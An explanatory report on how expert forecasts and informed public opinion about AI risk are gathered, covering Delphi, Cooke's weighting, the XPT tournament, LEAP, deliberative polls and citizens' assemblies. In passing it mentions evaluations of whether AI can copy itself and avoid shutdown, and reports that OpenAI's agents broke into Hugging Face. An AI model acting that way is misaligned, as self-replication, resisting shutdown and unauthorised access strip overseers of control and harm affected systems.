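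Experts can agree on a wrong answer, and sometimes nobody can check it. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments whose answers could be checked. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and the same in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists forecasting something new.

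Delphi can also put pressure on dissenters, who may move towards the group's median just because it is the median. Showing people reasons as well as numbers seems to help. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to be improvements.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a conversation. Experts first answer alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator and answer again in private. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 future quantities related to the Great Barrier Reef. The estimates generally improved after discussion. This suggests that conversation can help if people commit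 to a number beforehand and can revise it privately, though reef experts probably have less at stake in their disagreements than people arguing about AI.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organiser already knows the true answers, and the experts give ranges instead of single numbers. If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about 18 out of 20 should contain the true answer. An expert whose ranges contain it only ten times gets little or no weight. Among the rest, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because a range from zero to infinity is always right but useless. Fame doesn't affect the weights, so a well-known expert who is confidently wrong loses influence.

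In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional applications of the method. They calculated the weights from some of the test questions and tried them on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on a combined measure of accuracy and narrowness in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights were better at giving ranges that contained the truth as often as they should.

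| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written answers | Discussion with a facilitator | Not required |
| Revision | Over several rounds | Once, after discussion | Usually none |
| Usual weights | Equal | Equal | Based on test questions |
| Main danger for a quiet expert | Drifting towards the median | Deferring to confident speakers | Test questions that miss what the expert knows |

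Evidence from geopolitics also suggests that organisers can improve on a simple average. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The winning team's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and was 60% more accurate than the simple average of a control group. However, the control group worked alone and without training, so the improvement was not due to the method of combination alone.

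Extinction provides no such feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. An organiser could use questions about AI benchmark scores to test experts for Cooke's model, but skill at forecasting those scores may not carry over to judging the risk of catastrophe.

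### One outlier and three averages

Even if every expert gets equal weight, the organiser still has to choose which kind of average to use. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% and one puts it at 30%.

The median is the middle of the sorted answers. With ten answers it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which gives 0.5%.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number:

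(9 × 0.5% + 30%) ÷ 10 = 3.45%

The geometric mean of odds takes longer. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 0.5% means odds of about 0.00503, and 30% means odds of about 0.429. The organiser multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root, and turns the result, G, back into a probability:

G = (0.00503⁹ × 0.429)^(1/10) ≈ 0.00784

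G ÷ (1 + G) ≈ 0.78%

The precaution described earlier was worth taking if the risk was above 1%. The mean is above that threshold and the other two are not, so an organiser who chose the rule after seeing the answers could also choose the policy.

The next table changes only the tenth expert's answer.

| Tenth expert's estimate | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% | 3.45% | 0.78% |
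| 90% | 0.5% | 9.45% | 1.05% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.21% |

The median is the same in every row, so a lone dissenter cannot move it. High estimates move the mean far more than low ones do. A tenth expert at 30% accounts for 87% of the mean, while one who sees almost no danger lowers it only from 0.5% to 0.45%. The geometric mean of odds works with ratios, so extremely low estimates also have a large effect. One expert at one in a million cuts the result by more than half, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero regardless of the other nine. Organisers who use this rule have to decide beforehand how to handle answers of 0% and 100%.

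Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* includes an exchange about superforecasters' 2022 estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2030. The median was one in a million, but the standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points. For the spread to be that large, at least one person must have given a figure tens of thousands of times the median. The mean must also be more than 600 times the median, so the same answers could be reported as a risk of one in a million or of more than 600 in a million.

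The choice between the mean and the median depends on why the outlier disagrees, so no formula can settle it. If officials believe that each of the ten experts is equally likely to have the right probability, they should use the mean to calculate expected losses. If they think the outlier probably misread the question, the median is safer. Cooke's model would replace both guesses by weighting the experts according to their results on a test. If the worried expert earned half of the total weight, the combined estimate would be 15.25%, and if that expert earned none, it would be 0.5%. The other option is to publish all ten answers, so that readers can see that nine experts agree and one gives a much higher probability.

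### A tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to have people argue about existential risk under controlled conditions. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the others in subjects such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. The tournament's short-term forecasts about AI proved too cautious.

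*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-stage process. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in teams that mixed the two groups. In the final stage, each team saw another team's arguments. Participants had to write out their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

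Forecasters can't be rewarded today for being right about the year 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that reached beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts, predicted what the other participants would say, and earned rewards for how accurately they predicted the others' answers. Someone with a very unusual view could still score well by predicting those answers accurately.

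This also gave the organisers a possible way to weight the forecasts. Hadshar reports that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median among the best-scoring fifth was 0.088%. For AI experts, the corresponding figures were 3% and 0.24%. Weighting by this score would have sharply reduced the influence of the most worried participants. But it would have been doubtful, because the best-scoring fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

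According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the argument changed few people's minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. Superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive moved closer together, and the standard deviation fell by 38%. The standard deviation of AI experts' estimates rose by 35%, though only nine experts answered.

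In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find it puzzling that the two sides did not converge if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years, when events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were. These findings do not vindicate the sceptics, who did not move towards the other side either.

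The format may have contributed to the lack of agreement. In comments under the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were no longer fresh. Others had wanted calls instead of written threads. So the tournament is good evidence that months of slow written debate between large teams will not produce agreement, but weaker evidence about what a better conversation could achieve.

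The two groups had similar priorities even though they did not agree on the risk. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. An official deciding where to spend additional money could have used that answer without resolving the dispute over probabilities.

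### What separated the two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

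At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The concerned group's small shift owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

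Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The concerned group thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

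These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. Evidence about next year's AI models does not easily settle which starting point is better.

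The project asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and gives a particular reassuring event a 20% chance. If the event happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The question is informative because either answer would change the estimate, even though the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is still 25%.

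One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Cruxes that would close most of a gap are hard to find because if both sides knew of a question that would settle the matter and agreed on its likely answer, they would already disagree less.

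Over a longer period the camps were much closer. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Some sceptics also considered a 1% risk of extinction alarmingly high. Calling them dismissive because of their figure for 2100 would misrepresent them, which is an argument for collecting experts' reasons along with their numbers.

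In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and separately to estimate the chance of each. Comparing the two sets of answers showed that most of the disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how fast AI would improve. A hearing that set optimists about AI progress against pessimists would have missed the larger dispute.

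### A panel that answers every month

The tournament was a single event, whereas LEAP sends new questions to the same people about every month. At its launch in 2025, the panel had 339 experts. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Their written explanations averaged 92 words, so officials can see the reasoning as well as the forecasts.

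For many questions, panellists give a range of values instead of one. For example, the median expert's central forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, with a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Giving a range lets unsure people say how unsure they are, whereas a witness with five minutes to speak might leave out the doubt or stay silent.

A single wave covers many topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave, which asked about programming tests, junior hiring, company values and data centres. In 2026 the eighth wave repeated a question from the first. Asking the same panel a question again shows whether anyone has changed their mind, which separate surveys rarely show.

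Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, so it may not matter much which of these professions a government consults about the pace of AI progress. The same does not follow for danger, because Field found that safety researchers' views on it differed greatly from those of other academics and people in industry.

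One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The white paper first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, but panellists had been asked to estimate a share of votes, not the probability of the scenario.

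Two experts with very different beliefs could both predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Suppose the first sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it does not. The expected share is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%. The second sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, but expects only 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 4% if it does not. The expected share is again 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%.

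Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected the paper and its public summary. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction could not fix the survey answers, because some panellists had probably misread the question too. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

The institute chose the awkward wording so that the organisers could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but they can count the panel's votes. The mistake affected only one of the 18 questions, but it was the broadest one about the speed of AI progress, and people were most likely to quote that kind of result. In their 2026 study of the economy, Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios but asked directly for probabilities. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress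 a 61.4% chance.

### Where bias can still get in

Whether structured elicitation gives quiet experts their due weight depends mostly on whom the organiser invites. LEAP sought out prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. This is a sensible way to learn what such people think, but it leaves out experts who are quiet because few people have heard of them. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so recruitment may explain some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The adversarial collaboration chose equal numbers from two distant camps, as a hearing might. That was a good way to study their disagreement, but an average of the 22 answers could not be used to estimate the field's average view.

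Funding can raise similar doubts. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration and helped fund LEAP, and its staff referred some of the concerned participants. These ties are a reason to have someone else recruit a panel and see whether the results hold, though they don't show that Open Philanthropy influenced the answers.

Dropouts can also change a panel's balance. In the tournament, 19% of superforecasters left before the end, compared with 51% of experts. If 40 of the 80 experts were worried and 40 were not, and 26 of the worried ones finished but only 13 of the others, the worried would have gone from half of the experts to two-thirds without anyone changing their mind. One commenter suspected something like this, reasoning that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project are also more open to unusual ideas. Nobody has tested that theory. LEAP requires less time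 at once and seems to retain more people, with 277 experts answering its second wave.

Question wording remains a problem even for careful organisers. When LEAP asked about AI-assisted work, it showed panellists a current figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. A later version put the figure at about 4.1%. Panellists who reasoned upwards from 2% might have given higher forecasts if they had seen the newer figure. Much more seriously, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell almost a millionfold after people saw examples of rare events. A member of the institute's staff guessed that the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions.

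Decimal points can also make weak judgements look like measurements. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that this would happen by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. The difference is small, but it shows that nobody should base a policy on whether such a forecast is 3% or 4%.

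Short summaries make this worse by dropping the ranges and reasons. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that a blog post about LEAP's fifth wave made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment has a stake in this because its business depends on human superforecasters. Still, a panel can count every expert equally and mislead an official who reads only the headline number.

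## What does deliberative polling show about informed public opinion on AI?

Experts can estimate how likely an AI disaster is, but everyone who would live with the result should have a say in how much risk to accept for AI's benefits. Ordinary polls can ask the public, though many respondents will have given the subject little thought. Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of the voters in a September 2026 poll thought AI was moving too fast. That figure doesn't show how many voters would change their minds, in either direction, after hearing the best arguments for moving fast and for slowing down.

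The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to measure informed public opinion. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* justifies this method on the grounds that ordinary polls miss people's considered judgements and that people who volunteer their opinions are "likely to be unrepresentative".

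### How the method works

| Step | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Organisers invite a random sample | Self-selection |
| Participants answer a first survey | Nobody could otherwise tell whose views changed |
| They read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal | One-sided information |
| They discuss it in moderated groups of about ten, assigned at random | Like-minded company and dominant speakers |
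| Each group puts questions to experts who disagree with one another | Reliance on a single authority |
| Participants privately answer the survey again | Pressure to agree with the group |
| A control group answers both surveys without attending | Mistaking the effect of news for the effect of the event |

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run more than 150 of these polls. Many now take place by video, moderated by software that limits each speaking turn to 45 seconds and prompts people who have said nothing. Participants have rated the software at least as highly as human moderators.

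Participants answer the second survey privately, so the group never has to agree on anything. A stubborn member cannot block a joint statement, and a person who argued for one side all weekend can choose the other without explaining why. In America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 American voters, participants also gave their final answers without seeing their first ones, as *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) notes. That makes it harder to repeat an old answer just to be consistent.

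The control group lets organisers calculate how much the event itself changed opinions:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose average support for slowing AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, rises from 5.0 to 6.0 among participants. Among controls it rises from 5.0 to 5.7 because an AI accident was in the news. Deliberation accounts for only 0.3 points of the participants' change.

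Answering a survey twice can also change the results. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined two large polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The control participants had no briefing or discussion, but their answers still drew closer together on all but three of 115 questions. Without control participants, the organisers might have attributed such agreement to deliberation.

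### Can talkative people still sway the group?

In the same two polls, participants who began far from the average moved towards it only slightly more than similar people in the control groups did. Disagreement grew on 32 of the 115 questions. Participants did seem to reconsider their views, though. On 110 questions, their order from most opposed to most supportive changed more than the controls' order did, which would not have happened if everyone had just drifted towards the middle.

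The private survey counts quiet people's opinions, but talkative people may still influence those opinions. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 event on political reform, climate and the economy. They scored each group's discussion of a proposal from 0 (all opposed) to 2 (all supportive). A group that scored one point higher moved about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the ten-point opinion scale. Even members who had said nothing about the proposal moved about 1.2 points further.

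This is a correlation, and the briefing may have changed people's minds before anyone spoke. The link was also stronger in groups whose speakers supported their views with examples, which is the kind of persuasion defenders of deliberation want. Each forceful speaker reaches only about ten people, and across dozens of groups the effects of those on opposite sides largely cancel out, unless most of them lean the same way.

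Talking to people who disagree may itself help narrow the gap between parties. In four American deliberative polls, Hewitt and colleagues found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points. When they had other people discuss the same proposals one-to-one with a chatbot, average opinions tended to move in the same directions as in the polls, but the party gap did not shrink.

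### How far opinion moved in Meta's 2023 forum

Meta began working with the Stanford lab in 2022 on a poll about behaviour in virtual worlds. In a second forum in October 2023, they asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared the participants' changes of opinion on 36 proposals with those of 1,108 controls.

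The event had a statistically significant effect on 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two per country at the usual 5% threshold, so the American evidence is weak. The largest American shift was a 0.6-point drop in support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them, an idea participants had rated 5.1 out of 10 beforehand. In Brazil, support for it fell by 1.1 points.

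The lab points out, fairly, that an opinion is also informative if people still hold it after a weekend of counterarguments. But if most answers barely change, an ordinary survey would have given Meta nearly the same results for less money, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

Participants also became more favourable to AI in general. The share of Americans who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and the other three countries saw similar or larger increases. These figures are not adjusted for any change in the control group. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose by 12 percentage points over the same period, so some may have become more favourable to AI by trying it.

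Another deliberative poll, by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, did have a control group, and its results point in the same direction. According to a summary by Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, participants considered using AI to resettle refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole, and were more supportive overall after learning about these uses. Both polls concerned particular applications, so they provide little evidence of how people would react to a briefing on the worst things AI could do.

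### Who turns up

Random invitations do not remove self-selection, because people can decline. For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its panels, which people join voluntarily. A third said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited some of them, and 39% of those invited attended. At these rates, only about 13% of those interviewed would have taken part if the organisers had invited everyone who was interested.

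Comparing participants with the controls reveals only some of the resulting bias, because the controls had also expressed interest. Before the event, German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, even after weighting by age, gender and education. The participants were more cautious about several of them, such as allowing romantic relationships with chatbots.

Chang and colleagues' description of the participants as "highly representative" of their countries is hard to accept. Almost 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas the Pew Research Center found in February 2024 that 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. The sample was still far more representative of the public than respondents to an open consultation are likely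 to be.

### The national deliberation on Colorado's law

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on proposals in Colorado's AI act. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The act regulates systems that predict and decide rather than systems that generate text or pictures. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems.

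This agenda came from legislation, so the participants considered rules that lawmakers were debating. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, Colorado's legislature passed a weaker version and postponed its start to January 2027, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

The lab's overview describes the design but not how far opinions moved, which it leaves to a separate report. The groups are small, so any result would be imprecise. In a simple random sample of 202 people, the margin of error for a percentage is up to 7 points, and for 52 people it is up to 14. If 60% of the 52 Coloradans supported a rule, support across the state could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%.

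Small changes of opinion would be hard to detect too. A standard deviation of 3 points for individual changes, on a scale from 0 to 10, would fit the pattern of significant results among Meta's American participants. With that standard deviation, a shift would have to be about 0.55 points to reach significance in the national comparison and about 1.1 points in the Colorado comparison. An effect as large as the biggest American shift in Meta's forum could easily go undetected in Colorado.

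Even these calculations are optimistic, because people in the same group influence one another. In groups of ten, 52 people have only about five separate conversations, so one unusual conversation could noticeably change the total.

Organisers cannot yet solve this by adding simulated people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had AI agents, built from real respondents' records, repeat a 2017 South Korean poll. The agents reproduced neither the participants' starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

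### When companies choose the questions

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The partner companies were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action.

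Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that asked about their cultural norms over agents that guessed. Both summaries describe the findings in words instead of percentages, so readers cannot tell whether "favoured" means 55% or 90%, or how much of the support existed before anyone deliberated.

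One of the forum's two guiding questions was where users see the most value in AI agents, which a company could also ask in market research. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* lists better "product market fit" among the expected benefits, along with trust and common industry standards.

The organisers' main safeguard was outside review. Academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of the reviewers also answered participants' questions. The Collective Intelligence Project was not a complete outsider. It had advised the forum, and its paper *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes the organisation as collaborating with the forum. Nothing suggests that this biased the briefing, but reviewers who opposed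 the project would have tested the briefing more rigorously.

Company-sponsored polls can produce results that are inconvenient for the sponsor. Participants in Meta's 2023 poll turned against the unannounced use of past conversations, even though Meta builds personalised products. Companies also have a good reason to ask about product design, since they can act on the answers without waiting for a new law.

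Even with a fair briefing, participants can only judge the proposals they are given. If they are asked how much freedom to give an AI agent, they cannot say that companies should stop building more capable ones. The choice of proposals is a subtler influence than slanted evidence, and reviewers who only check the briefing will not catch it. An organiser could reduce this influence by letting critics of the sponsor add some of the proposals.

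Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a 2026 forum with more companies, but the forum's results do not appear to be public. In July 2026 the lab held an invitation-only symposium for industry leaders and researchers. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* gives its subject as trust, AI literacy and the obstacles to adopting AI, a framing that someone who thinks people are adopting AI too quickly would not have chosen.

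### Do the answers last?

After a deliberative poll, participants return to the same news and friends, so their old opinions may come back. The report on Meta's 2023 forum compares one survey before the event with one after it, so it cannot show whether changes in opinion lasted.

The lab has also done follow-up surveys on other subjects, including one of the 962 participants and 661 controls a year after a 2021 poll on climate and energy. Fishkin and colleagues had already found that the 2019 event affected how participants intended to vote a year later, apparently because it made them more engaged in politics. That effect lasted, but a person can stay engaged and still return to an earlier view of a particular policy.

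Informed opinion can stay steady across the population. The University of Maryland found that 80% of respondents wanted labels on all publicly shared deepfakes, within a few points of the 2024 result. There is more reason to expect opinion on AI agents to change. The Industry-Wide Forum took place eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and participants might now want stricter limits. If so, their earlier answers would be out of date even if nobody had forgotten what they learned.

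The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection, which applies even if the changes in opinion last. Most citizens never take part in the deliberation, so if it changes the participants' minds, many other citizens will disagree with the result and not feel that it represents them.

Defenders of deliberative polling usually say that its results show what everyone would think under good conditions. This changes the reference group from the actual public to an imagined, better-informed one. Suppose 30% of citizens support a pause in AI development, but 45% of participants do after deliberating. Supporters then have an amplification ratio of 1.5 relative to the actual public and 1 relative to the informed one. A government can defend following either public, but it should say which it has chosen.

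### The missing question about catastrophe

None of these polls appears to have included a question about AI causing a catastrophe. The table includes two later Meta forums, described in Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

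| Poll | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Chatbots' sources, personalities, use of personal data and relationships with users |
| Meta forum on AI agents | About 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How agents and users should interact |
| National deliberation, 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | AI in decisions about work, healthcare and housing |
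| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 in the US and India | Uses of AI agents and safeguards |
| Meta forum on wearable AI | 550 in the US and India | Privacy and control over recording |

These polls therefore do not show whether people start or stop worrying about extinction once they are informed. The rise in positive views of AI does not show this either, because people can expect AI to turn out well and still see a real chance of disaster, as many AI researchers do.

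The final survey gave participants nowhere to record a fear of catastrophe, so the results gave the companies that sponsored these forums almost no sign of that fear, however many participants held it. The forums therefore don't support critics who say that companies hear too much about extinction.

Pollsters have asked the public about severe harms from AI, although an organiser might reply that ordinary people cannot judge such a remote and technical danger. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told survey respondents that bad actors might use powerful AI to take down energy grids or seize control of military weapons. It briefed them but did not have them discuss the issues.

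The South Korean poll dealt with a real decision about a hazardous technology, whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. Participants could say what they wanted the government to do without calculating the probability of a meltdown.

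A poll on AI could divide the work in the same way. The briefing would give the range of experts' risk estimates and explain why they disagree. Participants would then say how high the risk must be before they would want a government to stop a company from training a more powerful model. If most chose 1%, the dispute between experts who say 0.1% and experts who say 5% would matter to the decision. If most chose 0.01%, both groups' estimates would be above the public's limit.

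## What can citizens' assemblies add?

In a deliberative poll, participants privately answer questions that somebody else wrote. Members of a citizens' assembly write their own proposals and vote on them, so they can raise concerns the organisers overlooked. They also have to agree on a text, which gives persuasive or stubborn members more influence than they would have in a private survey.

### From the lottery to the vote

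Organisers usually recruit members through two lotteries. They first invite thousands of people at random, then draw the members from those who volunteer, using quotas so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, region and income or education. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that the first lottery is harder to run in Germany and Italy, where municipalities keep the population registers.

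The members then learn about the subject, question experts, discuss it in small groups with facilitators, and draft recommendations. In an OECD review of cases up to 2019, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that these processes took an average of 3.7 full days spread over 6.6 weeks.

Each assembly sets its own rule for agreement. An Irish jury on AI in healthcare rated every recommendation on a five-point scale from "love it" to "loathe it", with "live with it" in the middle. A recommendation passed if at least 80% of jurors chose "live with it" or better (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*). With 24 jurors, that meant 20 votes, so five opponents could block a recommendation. A recommendation could also pass without any juror liking it. Reporting only that it passed doesn't distinguish enthusiasm from tolerance, as a deliberative poll would.

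### Three assemblies on AI

| | Belgium, 2024 | Ireland, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| Meetings | Three weekends | Six online sessions and a weekend | Two weekends |
| Recruitment | 16,200 letters, 1,170 volunteers | Open call, 371 full applications | 7,000 letters, 734 survey replies, 177 volunteers |
| Task | Say how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities are, and what to focus on for five years | "Should we increase the use of AI (Artificial Intelligence) in healthcare in Ireland?" | Choose the main issues and propose responses |
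| Result | Nine messages | 25 recommendations | 20 proposals |

Belgium's foreign ministry convened its panel while the country held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) records in its report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, that members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them. They wanted several European AI companies to grow so that no single one dominated. They also wanted the EU to lead the way towards global agreements on AI's ethics, climate impact and social effects.

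IPPOSI, a body that brings together patients' organisations, scientists and industry, organised the Irish jury. Jurors asked for a regulator with the power to penalise breaches, a separate commissioner to handle complaints, and contingency plans in case AI systems fail, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*. They also wanted patients to be able to choose care without AI where feasible. Silicon Republic's *Citizens' jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland* (2025) reports that a proposal to assess AI's use in mental health treatment did not pass.

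Under the guidance that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce, organisers should avoid yes-or-no questions and have a good reason for using the word "should". The jury's question, which dlr PPN's *Public Invited to Deliver Verdict on Role of AI in Healthcare* gives in full, breaks both rules and asks only about using more AI. The jurors got around the wording by attaching conditions to their answer.

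The Swiss assembly met at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Its members sorted their concerns into eight groups, narrowed these to five, and wrote proposals on each. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists proposals for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, stronger copyright, and a cybercrime task force. Most submissions to the White House were also about copyright. The Swiss result suggests that people who never volunteer their views can share that concern while having many others.

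### What agreement adds and what it costs

The text an assembly agrees on can include the reasons for its demands. The Belgian panel argued that the EU's AI Act was wrong to treat deepfakes as low risk, because people who can no longer tell real images from fake ones stop trusting reliable information too. A poll might have recorded only that most participants wanted stricter rules.

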